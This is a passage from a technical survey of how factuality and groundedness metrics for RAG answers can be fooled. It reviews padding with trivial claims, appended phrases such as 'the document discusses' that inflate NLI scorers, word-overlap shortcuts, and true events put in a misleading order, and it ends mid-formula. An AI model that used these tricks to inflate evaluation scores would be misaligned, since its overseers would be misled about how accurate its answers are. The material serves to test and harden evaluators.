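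*Characterizing Deep Research* (2025), a benchmark for systems that research a question and report what they find, defines a standard score that averages over claims and a strict one that takes the minimum. Reporting both is a reasonable compromise. The separate claim counts from the first section also help, because padding doesn't change the number of unsupported claims. Neither method helps with an answer made up entirely of safe claims, because every claim scores 1.

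### Biographies made of filler

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much filler raises scores on existing metrics, mainly FActScore, which splits a biography into short claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. The paper points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is human.

Jiang and colleagues began by writing filler about five people by hand, in two styles. The uninformative style stated only trivial things, such as that the footballer Adil Rami exists, can move and has some reputation. The repetitive style restated one easy fact, for example that Rami plays football, is a professional footballer and has a career in football. Given these examples, the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote more filler about people from a new set of 1,024 Wikipedia subjects. They then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much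 weaker model, to write filler in response to ordinary requests for a biography.

They ran similar tests in other subject areas, and with SAFE, a metric that checks claims against search results. CORE is their remedy, a filter that decides which claims count. These are the main results for Mistral:

| Subject and metric | Ordinary text | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
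| Biographies, FActScore with CORE | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| Biographies, SAFE with CORE | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
| Geography, FActScore with CORE | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Medicine, SAFE with CORE | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

Without CORE, filler scored higher than ordinary text every time, although the gain was almost zero for uninformative medical text, where ordinary answers already scored well. The most damaging result came from GPT-2, whose uninformative biographies scored 82.2% on FActScore, far above the 54.0% that Mistral got for real ones. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%, probably because a model has to get at least one fact right before repeating it can help. Mistral also split the text into claims and verified them in these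 tests, but GPT-2's score suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the same model writing and checking the text.

Filler can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took clean biographies, picked out the claims that FActScore accepted, and used GPT-3.5 to make about half of them false. They then used GPT-4o to merge the claims back into readable text and appended filler from the tuned models. After fewer than ten sentences of filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones. With CORE, their scores stayed fairly level and never exceeded those of the clean versions.

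A RAG checker uses its own retrieved passages instead of Wikipedia or search results, so filler has to follow from those passages, as "The shop has rules about returned items" does. A strict scorer should label "The shop has customers" neutral if the passage doesn't establish it, even though the claim may be obvious. The dilution arithmetic is the same for RAG, but the percentages in the table may differ, so a developer should repeat the test with filler written from their own documents.

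### How CORE chooses which claims count

CORE works between the splitting of a text and the checking of its claims:

1. An NLI model checks that each claim follows from the sentence it came from, since splitters sometimes invent things.
2. The NLI model compares every pair of claims. If either entails the other, CORE can keep only one of them.
3. Each claim gets a weight for how much it adds to what a reader would assume anyway.
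4. A solver finds the set of compatible claims with the highest total weight.
5. The original metric checks only those claims and reports the share with support.

With $x_i = 1$ for a claim that CORE keeps and $x_i = 0$ for one that it drops, the solver's problem is

$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

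A further constraint requires a set share of the kept claims to have passed the check in step 1.

The weights depend on a list of *bleached claims*, statements that are true of practically anything in the domain. The list for biographies has nine, including "X is a person", "X exists" and "somebody knows X". Someone can write the list by hand, or a language model can generate it. The weight of a claim $c$ is

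$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \big(-\log p(c \mid h)\big)$$

where $H$ is the list and $p(c \mid h)$ is the probability that $c$ is true given the bleached claim $h$. An NLI model retrained to output probabilities estimates this. A claim that is almost certain gets a weight near 0, and a claim with a 1% chance of being true gets 4.6.

An ordinary NLI model then checks whether any bleached claim entails $c$. If one does, the weight should drop to zero. CORE subtracts a small constant from every weight, which makes the weights of these claims negative, so the solver leaves them out. (The formula for this step in the paper's appendix has the opposite effect as printed, so anyone rebuilding CORE should follow the description.)

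The padded refund answer has five claims and a support rate of 4/5. If the bleached claims for the shop are "The shop has rules about returned items" and "The shop refunds some items", two of the three added claims drop out. The third, about swapping, and the exchange claim entail each other, so only one of them stays. The false promise and the exchange claim remain, and the score returns to 1/2.

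The weights also determine which version of a fact counts. In one example, a splitter turns a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into increasingly general claims, from his being the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969 to his being a pilot. With equal weights, the choice between these claims would be arbitrary, but CORE's weights favor the most specific one. This penalizes partly wrong sentences more heavily. If the year is wrong, the full claim fails, and "was a pilot" no longer earns any credit.

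Partly for that reason, ordinary text also loses points. The loss was small for biographies under SAFE (0.4 points) but large for medical answers, which fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Some of the loss may be deserved, since real answers contain filler too. But medical answers also contain general statements that patients need, and the filter may be discarding them. The results don't show how much of the loss is deserved, because Jiang and colleagues judged the metrics by how they scored known bad text, without human labels for ordinary text.

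CORE also needs many more model calls. An answer with 41 claims has 820 pairs of claims, and checking each pair in both directions takes 1,640 calls. Checking the same claims against five documents takes 205 scorer calls. Jiang and colleagues call the overhead minimal because the extra work can run in parallel.

The scores barely changed with either of two other NLI models, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. But this comparison used ordinary biographies, where the filter has fewer claims to remove. The filter still counts a repeated claim as new if the NLI model misses the paraphrase, and it does the same with an empty statement that isn't on its list.

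### Newer measures of how much a claim adds

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, replace the list with counts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all entities of the relevant type and $E_c$ is the subset that fits the claim. Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 135,340 were born in England and 20,313 in London. "Born in England" therefore scores 0.28, "born in London" scores 0.39, and "is a person" scores 0. Goren and colleagues remove duplicate claims before adding up the scores, so repeating a claim doesn't raise the total. The measure only works where somebody has counted the entities. No database records how many shops exchange opened items, so a help desk would still need a list like CORE's, or human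 ratings.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, score a system on both support and detail. Their method goes through the claims in a finished draft and either keeps each one, replaces it with a coarser version or removes it. A supported claim scores 1 point at full detail and 0.6 in its coarse version, an omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores −1. They tested several ways of choosing between the three options on 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in answer to 2,280 prompts.

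| Method | Support among claims kept | Detail kept | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole draft | 92.30% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Keep or refuse each whole answer | 98.25% | 62.92% | 0.607 |
| Choose for each claim, fixed thresholds | 99.34% | 86.33% | 0.852 |
| Choose for each claim, tuned thresholds | 98.65% | 93.81% | 0.913 |

The fixed thresholds rank first by support, but the tuned thresholds score more points because they keep 7.5 percentage points more detail and lose 0.7 percentage points of support. That seems right for most uses, although someone with different priorities could change the 0.6. A bigger weakness for auditing is that the method compares each answer with the system's own draft, so a system with vague drafts could keep 100% of its detail and still tell the user very little.

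Informative claims can still be irrelevant to the question. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) weights claims by their importance to the question, so "X is a song" counts for little if the question is about another aspect of X. This suits RAG better than weighting by surprise alone. CORE can also account for relevance by multiplying each claim's weight by a yes-or-no relevance judgement.

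*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) includes a simpler remedy for repetition alone, a recall score that counts only unique claims, up to a target number $K$. An answer that states the exchange policy four times gets the same recall as one that states it once.

### Vague answers in RAG evaluations

Models that haven't been tuned to produce filler also differ in how much they state. In the motor-racing benchmark from *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, six models explained race decisions. In Portuguese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision of the six, at 0.815, but stated 84% of the relevant facts, while the others stated between 46% and 51%. Ranking the models by support would put Claude last, but it ranks first by a wide margin on F1, which combines precision and recall.

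Asking five of the models, in English, to state every supportable fact didn't fix the omissions. Their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. The benchmark uses structured data and has no human judges, so these figures don't transfer directly to retrieved passages. Still, some RAG evaluations measure little besides support. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of RAG for questions about AI policy, used Ragas's *Faithfulness* as its only key metric for generated answers.

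*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that models add more speculative details as their answers get longer, so the share of correct claims falls. If a system's support rate rises with length instead, someone should read the longer answers to check for padding.

*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a direct test. Its 144 tests for RAG evaluators cover nine questions, each with sixteen variations of the passages and answer. In some variations the answer leaves out relevant information, or wrongly claims that the passages don't contain an answer. The evaluator must score completeness separately from faithfulness.

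Completeness was hard to judge. GPT-4 met the expected completeness score in 88.9% of tests, close to the human rate of 92.4%, but GPT-3.5-turbo did so in only 50.0%, and the larger version of Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluation, in 25.0%. A developer who adds a completeness score to catch vague answers should therefore test that score too.

None of the sixteen variations in *GroUSE* is an answer that stays on topic but makes no specific claims, so a tester has to write one. *GroUSE* does include a useful test for the opposite mistake, which is marking down a short answer that covers all the key points and deserves full marks. Padding can also lower a score by accident. In one *GroUSE* example, Ragas gave a faithfulness score of 0.75 to an answer about Pluto and Neptune that contained irrelevant statements, although the passages supported all of them.

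*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn RAG conversations, first uses a judge to check whether a response amounts to "I don't know". Such a response scores 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it is answerable. An attempt to answer an unanswerable question also scores 0. The usual metrics score every other response. "It depends on the item's condition" isn't a refusal, so it would probably reach the faithfulness metric and get full marks.

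Filters for vague statements don't solve this either. *VeriFact* (2025), which checks clinical text against patient records, flags statements such as "He was late to this", where the reader can't tell what "this" is. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) similarly requires a verifiable claim to avoid vague terms and identify what it refers to. The generic refund answer is clear about what it refers to but tells the customer nothing useful, and these filters mostly don't measure usefulness.

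### Evasion and warranted caution

A general statement is the right answer when the passages support nothing more specific. Huang and colleagues give the example of a draft that correctly says an agreement was signed in Geneva but adds a year that the evidence doesn't support. Dropping the year is better than deleting the sentence. Goren and colleagues discuss Google's chatbot Bard, which claimed in 2023 that the James Webb telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope had taken such pictures, but they weren't the first, so a slightly weaker claim would have been true. Human and language-model judges generally preferred answers that Goren and colleagues' method had made less specific in this way, though the strength of that preference depended on which model wrote the answers.

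A higher FActScore doesn't show that making the claims less specific was justified. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* compares four ways of rewriting claims to be less specific, and all four raised FActScore. One used a Llama 3 model that had not been trained for the task and often did not follow the certainty level in the prompt. The scores rose even though the evaluation checked only claims that passed CORE's filter.

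Given a man's date of birth, one of the trained rewriters first gave only the year, which is sensible caution if the exact day is in doubt. When asked for more certainty, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". This evasion is useless to a reader, and nobody would think to put it on a list of bleached claims.

What separates evasion from caution is whether the passages entail a more specific answer to the same question. To test for this, a tester can keep the answer the same and change the passage:

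| Passage on opened items | "Whether we refund an item depends on its condition." | "We don't refund opened items." |
|---|---|---|
| "Opened items can be exchanged but are not refunded." | Supported, but evasive | Supported and useful |
| "We refund some opened items and refuse others, depending on their condition." | Supported and useful | Contradicted |

The generic answer has a support rate of 1 with both passages. A check for vagueness should reject that answer with the first passage and accept it with the second. If the check rejects the answer both times, it will push the system towards definite statements that the shop's policy doesn't support.

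## Testing with added phrases and meaning-preserving rewrites

The copied and generic answers pass because the passages entail them. Trained scorers also make mistakes about entailment, many of which depend on how a claim is worded. A tester can look for these mistakes by rewriting an answer without changing its meaning, which shouldn't change the score, or by adding a phrase that states no facts, which shouldn't raise it. Neither test requires knowing whether the original answer was correct.

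### Word overlap as a shortcut

An NLI model trained on labelled sentence pairs can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, and in the usual datasets, shared words predict entailment well. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 pairs, for pairs where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these and did not in only 261. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise that was missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify those correctly by learning a separate rule for negation, while still using word overlap everywhere else.

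To test whether models do this, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The overlap shortcut gives the wrong label for half of them. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". The two sentences are equally plausible, so a model can't get the label right by judging the hypothesis alone.

Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, scored well on MNLI's test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the answer was entailment. When it wasn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and BERT got 0% on pairs like the one about the lawyer. Online workers also found HANS fairly hard, but their accuracy was similar on both halves (75% and 77%), so they weren't using the shortcut.

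Those models are old, but the test is easy to repeat on a newer scorer. The refund passage contains the sentence "Opened items can be exchanged but are not refunded." Rearranging its nine words gives "Opened items are refunded but can not be exchanged", which is wrong on both points, so a scorer that passes it is relying mostly on word overlap.

### Negation words and typical phrasing

Another shortcut uses only the hypothesis and relies on the habits of the people who write hypotheses for NLI datasets. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is vaguer ("at least three people"), the neutral one adds a motive (providing for her family), and the contradiction contains "not". A simple classifier trained on many such hypotheses,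 without the premises, predicted a large share of the labels correctly, many more than it would by always choosing the most common label.

The strength of the habit depends on who writes the sentences. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negations when lay people wrote the sentences, but only one of the top three was a negation when experts wrote them.

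If a claim's wording affects its label regardless of the passage, a RAG system can gain points through wording alone. The good refund answer could also lose points for containing "don't", while the false one ("Yes. We refund opened items within 14 days") contains no negation.

A developer can measure a scorer's bias toward certain phrasing by replacing every retrieved passage with unrelated text, such as a recipe. No claim about refunds should then count as supported, so the highest-scoring claims show which phrasing the scorer favors.

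### Easy and hard summaries

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, revised November 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace looked for similar shortcuts in more recent scorers. They tested AlignScore, MiniCheck, the learned version of SummaC, UniEval, QuestEval, and GPT-4o-mini with a grading prompt. UniEval turns evaluation into yes-or-no questions for a trained model, and QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers.

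They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features only, such as shared word pairs, shared names, the proportion of new words and the length of the summary relative to its source. They classed summaries as easy if the network labelled them correctly with high confidence, and as hard if it labelled them wrongly with high confidence. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries. Performance fell sharply for QuestEval and SummaC, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

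Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect scorer, because wrong human labels are more common in the hard group. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the network matches the truth 75% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 14% of the items it appears to get wrong are mislabelled, compared with under 2% of those it appears to get right. A perfect scorer would then seem to be 86% accurate on one group and 98% on the other. The split is still useful for comparing scorers, since all are measured against the same labels, but someone should reread the hard items before drawing conclusions from the size of the drop.

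### Real corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace then used summaries that annotators had marked as inconsistent with the source and corrected with as few changes as possible. Scores should rise after a correction. For comparison, they had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways meant to keep the facts the same, such as paraphrasing, shortening or reordering them.

QuestEval and SummaC did not score the corrected summaries meaningfully higher. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores when a rewrite introduced negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". GPT-4o-mini distinguished corrections from harmless edits most consistently.

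One edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source and left the summary's errors in place. On SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, this often raised the score at least as much as a real correction did.

The support rate should rise a little in this case, because the added sentence is supported. But if $f$ of an answer's $n$ claims are unsupported, correcting them all and adding one supported claim have very different effects:

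$$\text{gain from correcting} = \frac{f}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{gain from adding} = \frac{f}{n(n+1)}$$

The correction should therefore raise the score $n+1$ times as much, or four times as much for an answer with three claims. Averaging can't explain why the two gains were similar. A likely explanation is that these scorers gave mediocre scores to reworded sentences, correct or not, and high scores to sentences taken from the source.

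### Phrases with no content

To find wording that raises scores by itself, Ramprasad and Wallace took the top fifth of summaries by each metric and picked out word pairs that were unusually common in them. These included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into "the document discusses". To vouch for the summary, they also wrote the sentence "The summary entails the information the document discusses." They varied the wording slightly to suit each metric.

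Submitted in place of a summary, these phrases scored over 0.2 higher than the original summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. These gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by small models such as Llama-7B. Scores from GPT-4o-mini hardly changed, but language-model judges rely partly on their own knowledge, which is a different weakness.

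Ramprasad and Wallace also give individual examples, which they describe as cherry-picked. In the AlignScore example, the score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4's UK release date rises from 0.33 to 0.76. These examples show how large the effect can be, not its typical size. The "plain average" column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Scorer | Original summary | Phrase alone | Plain average | Summary with phrase |
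|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| SummaC (learned) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

In the MiniCheck and UniEval examples, averaging accounts for the whole increase. The scorer mistakenly gives a nearly perfect score to a phrase with no facts in it, and the pipeline averages that score with the real claim's score. Taking the minimum instead would have left both summaries at their original scores. The AlignScore and SummaC scores rose by more than averaging explains, so the added phrase may also change how these metrics score or combine the rest of the text.

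RAG answers often contain phrases like these, such as "According to the returns policy", even when no one is trying to game a metric. To test for the effect, a developer can add "This answer is consistent with the returns policy" to the false refund answer. They should also try a bland sentence, such as Ramprasad and Wallace's sentence about complex topics requiring "a multifaceted approach". If both additions raise the score equally, the checker gives higher scores for any extra sentence. If only the first does, removing statements about the answer or the documents before scoring may be enough.

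### Whether the phrase test is fair

A scorer's developer might object that it wasn't trained on anything like "the document discusses" on its own, so its score for that phrase tells us little. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these metrics as working for any source and summary, and that it isn't clear what a normal input would be.

How much this objection matters depends on how the scores are used. On a leaderboard or in a filter, somebody gains from a higher score, so wording that raises it is likely to appear eventually. The objection is stronger when a developer scores the ordinary output of a system that nobody has tuned to the metric. Even then, the words in the phrase came from real summaries with high scores, so the scorer may give higher scores to systems that happen to write that way. Counting such phrases in each system's answers would show whether this could affect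 a comparison.

### Rewriting summaries of long documents

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) repeated the rewriting tests with longer sources. They used 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 long answers to questions about computer science papers. The last set is the closest to RAG, because each answer draws on several documents.

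GPT-4o rewrote each text in seven ways. For most of the metrics, a program then found the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, scored the summary sentence against each of them and kept the highest score. It averaged these scores over the summary. MiniCheck could take whole documents as input. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the summary given the source.

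These are the average scores for the legal summaries, leaving out two of the milder rewrites:

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC (simple) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
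| SummaC (learned) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck and UniEval scores were steady except under negation. Paraphrasing lowered scores by about a quarter for AlignScore and about a third for the learned version of SummaC. The average change can understate instability, since a rise of 0.2 on one summary cancels a fall of 0.2 on another, so Mujahid and colleagues also averaged the size of the changes, ignoring direction. By that measure, scores were least stable on the legal texts and most stable on the computer science answers, perhaps because several papers repeat the same evidence.

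The negation results are hard to interpret because many of the negated rewrites seem to have changed the meaning. When an NLI model compared the rewritten sentences with the original summaries, it marked 54% to 68% of the negated ones as contradictions, and no more than about 5% for any other type of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a high rate is expected and doesn't prove the rewrites wrong, since a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. The NLI model may also be reacting to the word "not".

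But one of their own examples changes a statement that neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics into one that they do not, which should lower the score. On the science fiction summaries, negation barely changed the learned SummaC score (0.23 to 0.22) and slightly raised AlignScore's (0.18 to 0.20). These scorers could be robust, or they could have missed real errors. Only human labels for the rewritten sentences would show which.

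A developer can avoid the problem by writing the negations by hand. "Opened items are not refunded" and "It is not the case that opened items are refunded" mean the same thing, so their scores should match.

One pipeline setting changed AlignScore's average for the legal summaries more than any rewrite did. Adding two neighboring sentences on each side of the retrieved sentence raised the average for the unaltered summaries from 0.36 to 0.64.

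Scores also varied with how much of the source a claim covered, which Mujahid and colleagues measured by the claim's average similarity to all the sentences in the source. On the stories and judgments, claims with high similarity tended to get lower scores. This is compatible with the earlier finding that general claims are easy to support, because general claims can need very different amounts of evidence. One sentence is enough to support "The shop has rules about returned items", while "The applicant lacked procedural safeguards" may summarize several pages of a judgment. On the computer science answers, many of the metrics showed the opposite trend. There were no human labels to check against, so the lower scores weren't necessarily mistakes.

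Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found a similar pattern on a wider range of data, using 11 datasets that included RAG answers. The five metrics they tested were biased against heavily paraphrased outputs and outputs that drew on distant parts of the source.

### Edits that do change the meaning

A scorer could pass every rewriting test by giving all answers the same score, so these tests should be paired with others in which a small edit makes a claim false. *GO FIGURE* (2020) simulated errors in this way, controlling how many each summary contained. *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2021) applied four kinds of edit to six collections of claims, producing 24 test sets. Three kinds replaced words with their antonyms, changed numbers, or changed names. The fourth removed a phrase or clause and was meant to leave the claim correct. In a manual check of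 50 examples of each kind, over 90% had the right label.

The antonym results are the clearest. The table below gives the share of claims each checker accepted before and after an antonym made them false. These shares are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming every unedited claim is correct. The first three checkers are NLI models trained on MNLI, and DAE checks grammatical relations between words.

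| Checker | Copied sentence | Copied, with antonym | Human-written summary | Summary, with antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76% | 72% | 77% | 60% |
| RoBERTa | 93% | 88% | 52% | 48% |
| ELECTRA | 80% | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| DAE | 67% | 65% | 78% | 75% |
| FEQA | 81% | 72% | 37% | 27% |
| FactCC | 73% | 65% | 41% | 37% |

Reversing a copied sentence lowered the acceptance rate by only two to nine points. RoBERTa accepted 88% of the reversed sentences, much as expected from the HANS results. FactCC rejected most of the human-written summaries, right or wrong, because these summaries shared less wording with the source. Its accuracy on them rose from 41% to 63% after the edit only because the edit made rejection the correct answer.

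Mujahid and colleagues, like Ramprasad and Wallace, mostly measure how much scores change after edits that shouldn't matter, while Chen and colleagues mostly test edits that should. A developer needs both results for the same scorer. For the refund passage, a developer could take a correct claim containing "not refunded", change the phrase to "not reimbursed" in one copy and "refunded" in another, and check that the second edit changes the score far more than the first.

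### Taking the best score from many passages

Checkers usually compare a claim with every retrieved passage and keep the highest score, so an unsupported claim gets a new chance to pass with each passage. If the scorer wrongly accepts it with probability $e$ for any one passage, and errors on different passages are independent, the chance that it passes against at least one of $m$ passages is

$$1-(1-e)^m$$

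If the scorer has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each pair, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly accepts at least one is 23% with five passages, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. To keep that chance at 5% with ten passages, the scorer could wrongly accept only about 0.5% of individual pairs.

Real errors aren't independent, because the wording of a claim may lead a scorer to accept it against every passage. With ten passages, the overall rate of accepting false claims would be 5% if all the errors coincided and 50% if none did. The true rate for a given checker should be somewhere in between, and a developer can measure it by checking the same false claims against one passage, then five, then ten. The extra passages should be irrelevant to the claims, so that any increase in the pass rate comes from errors.

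Splitting documents into sentences makes this worse. The legal judgments used by Mujahid and colleagues averaged 386 sentences. Comparing a false claim with all of them would give it a 32% chance of passing, even at an error rate of 0.1% per sentence. Retrieving a few similar sentences first reduces the number of comparisons, but it also selects the sentences worded most like the claim, and a scorer that relies on overlap is most likely to be wrong on those.

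Joining the passages into one premise gives the claim only one chance to pass and helps when the evidence is spread over two passages, but some scorers handle long premises badly. If the checker has to use the maximum score across passages, the developer should set the threshold using complete answers and the usual number of passages, because a threshold chosen on single passage-claim pairs will be too lenient.

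### Training on adversarial examples

Adding training examples where a shortcut fails helps a model that relies on that shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on MNLI didn't drop (84.4%, compared with 84.1% before).

The improvement didn't always carry over to new patterns. When McCoy and colleagues left passive sentences that entail their hypotheses out of the training data, BERT scored 0% on them. The data still contained many passives that don't entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned a different shortcut, rejecting passives in general.

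Chen and colleagues got a similar result with FactCC. They trained one version on a large sample of its original data and a second on the same sample plus 34,912 edited examples. On edited claims from FactCC's own test set, the first version caught 9% of antonym errors and the second caught 80%. Both were about 88% accurate on the unedited claims. But the training examples used the same kinds of edit as the test. On unedited human-written summaries, where the problem is paraphrase, the second version was only slightly more accurate than the first, at 58% compared with 54%.

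*VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for useful training examples. A language model writes hypotheses, and the pipeline keeps those that the NLI model gets wrong. It adds an example to the training data only if three other language models agree on the label. After several rounds, a small RoBERTa model's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, the dataset it was originally trained on. It also rose from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples, and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI.

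These are good gains from a few thousand examples. Some of the improvement on MNLI may come from more varied training text, since the generated hypotheses averaged 16 or 17 words, compared with 7 or 8 in SNLI. Kazoom and colleagues tested the model on NLI datasets, not on groundedness checking or added phrases, so a developer can't assume that it would still judge an answer correctly when "the document discusses" is added.

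Anyone retraining a scorer this way should keep at least one kind of edit out of the training data. For example, they could train on antonyms and added phrases, then test on reordered sentences and handwritten negations. The test also needs correct answers that contain the same added phrases, because a scorer can learn to reject every claim that begins with "According to the returns policy", including correct ones.

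## Testing with misleading answers made of supported statements

Even a scorer that ignored wording and judged every claim correctly could pass a misleading answer. Readers assume that events happened in the order they are told, that a name refers to the same person throughout, and that the writer has mentioned any caveats. Splitting the answer into separate claims removes these assumptions, so the scorer never tests them.

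| What the passages contain | Answer | What a reader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "On Monday the shop refused Ms Reyes a refund. On Tuesday she posted a bad review." | "Ms Reyes posted a bad review. The shop refused her a refund." | The shop was getting back at her |
| A page on the swimmer Dick Hanley, born in 1936, and one on Dick Hanley of American football, who died in 1970 | "Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970." | One man died in his thirties |
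| "Opened items can be exchanged. An exchange ends the warranty." | "You can exchange yours." | The exchange has no drawbacks |

All three answers have a support rate of 1. The support rate adds up separate verdicts, so the order of the claims doesn't affect it, and a different passage can support each claim.

The faults have different causes, though. The answers about Ms Reyes and Dick Hanley pass because of a pipeline error. An ideal scorer would reject them if it compared the whole answer with both passages and read it as an ordinary reader does. The warranty answer would still pass because the passage entails all of it, which is a gap in the definition of groundedness.

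### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of misordered stories. Each of its 1,303 items has a source text and a correct summary. The sources average about 4,200 words, and about half are literary texts and half are television transcripts.

For each summary, GPT-4o-mini listed the events in chronological order and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new version. It was given one event at a time and told that each happened next, because it often failed to keep the false order when given the whole list at once. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the false version, she goes out with John first, and this seems to provoke Mike's violence.

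Items are harder when fewer event pairs are in the wrong order. The share of misordered pairs is 80–90% for easy items, 55–65% for medium, 30–40% for hard and 5–15% for extreme. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so an easy version reverses 36 to 40 of them and an extreme version reverses 3 to 6.

Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 false versions. They judged that, at every level, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original, at least 98% kept the same events, and at least 94% read smoothly.

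The results are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| AlignScore | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| SummaC (learned) | 56.54 | 56.02 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 54.57 | 54.93 | 54.71 | 54.63 | 54.71 |
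| SummaC (simple) | 51.13 | 51.69 | 51.96 | 51.70 | 51.62 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |

FActScore and the whole-text judge used the same model, so FActScore did nearly 14 points worse because it splits the text into short facts. A true summary and its shuffled version break down into the same facts, so they get the same score. A sentence can keep some of the order, as in "she left after he hit her", which is probably why Zheng and colleagues found that sentence-based scorers did slightly better.

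But those scorers show little sign of detecting order at all. If they did, they should have done better on the heavily shuffled stories, as GPT-4o-mini did, but their scores are almost flat across the four levels. AlignScore and the learned SummaC beat a simple count of shared word pairs by only one or two points, and the simple SummaC scored about three points below that count. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the false versions, while people wrote the original summaries, so the scores may reflect a difference in style.

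Language-model judges could score higher than 64.23. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the judges had no worked examples. Larger models also tended to do better in the test. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 50.9, and one with 32 billion scored 63.5. A developer considering a newer judge should rerun the test.

### Adding event order to the score

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is DoveScore, which keeps the separate claims but also checks their order. A language model first sorts the claims into events ("Dr. Lin submitted her resignation") and descriptions ("Octopuses have three hearts"), then checks each one against the source. Next it puts the supported events in order twice, as they happened according to the source and according to the answer. The score is

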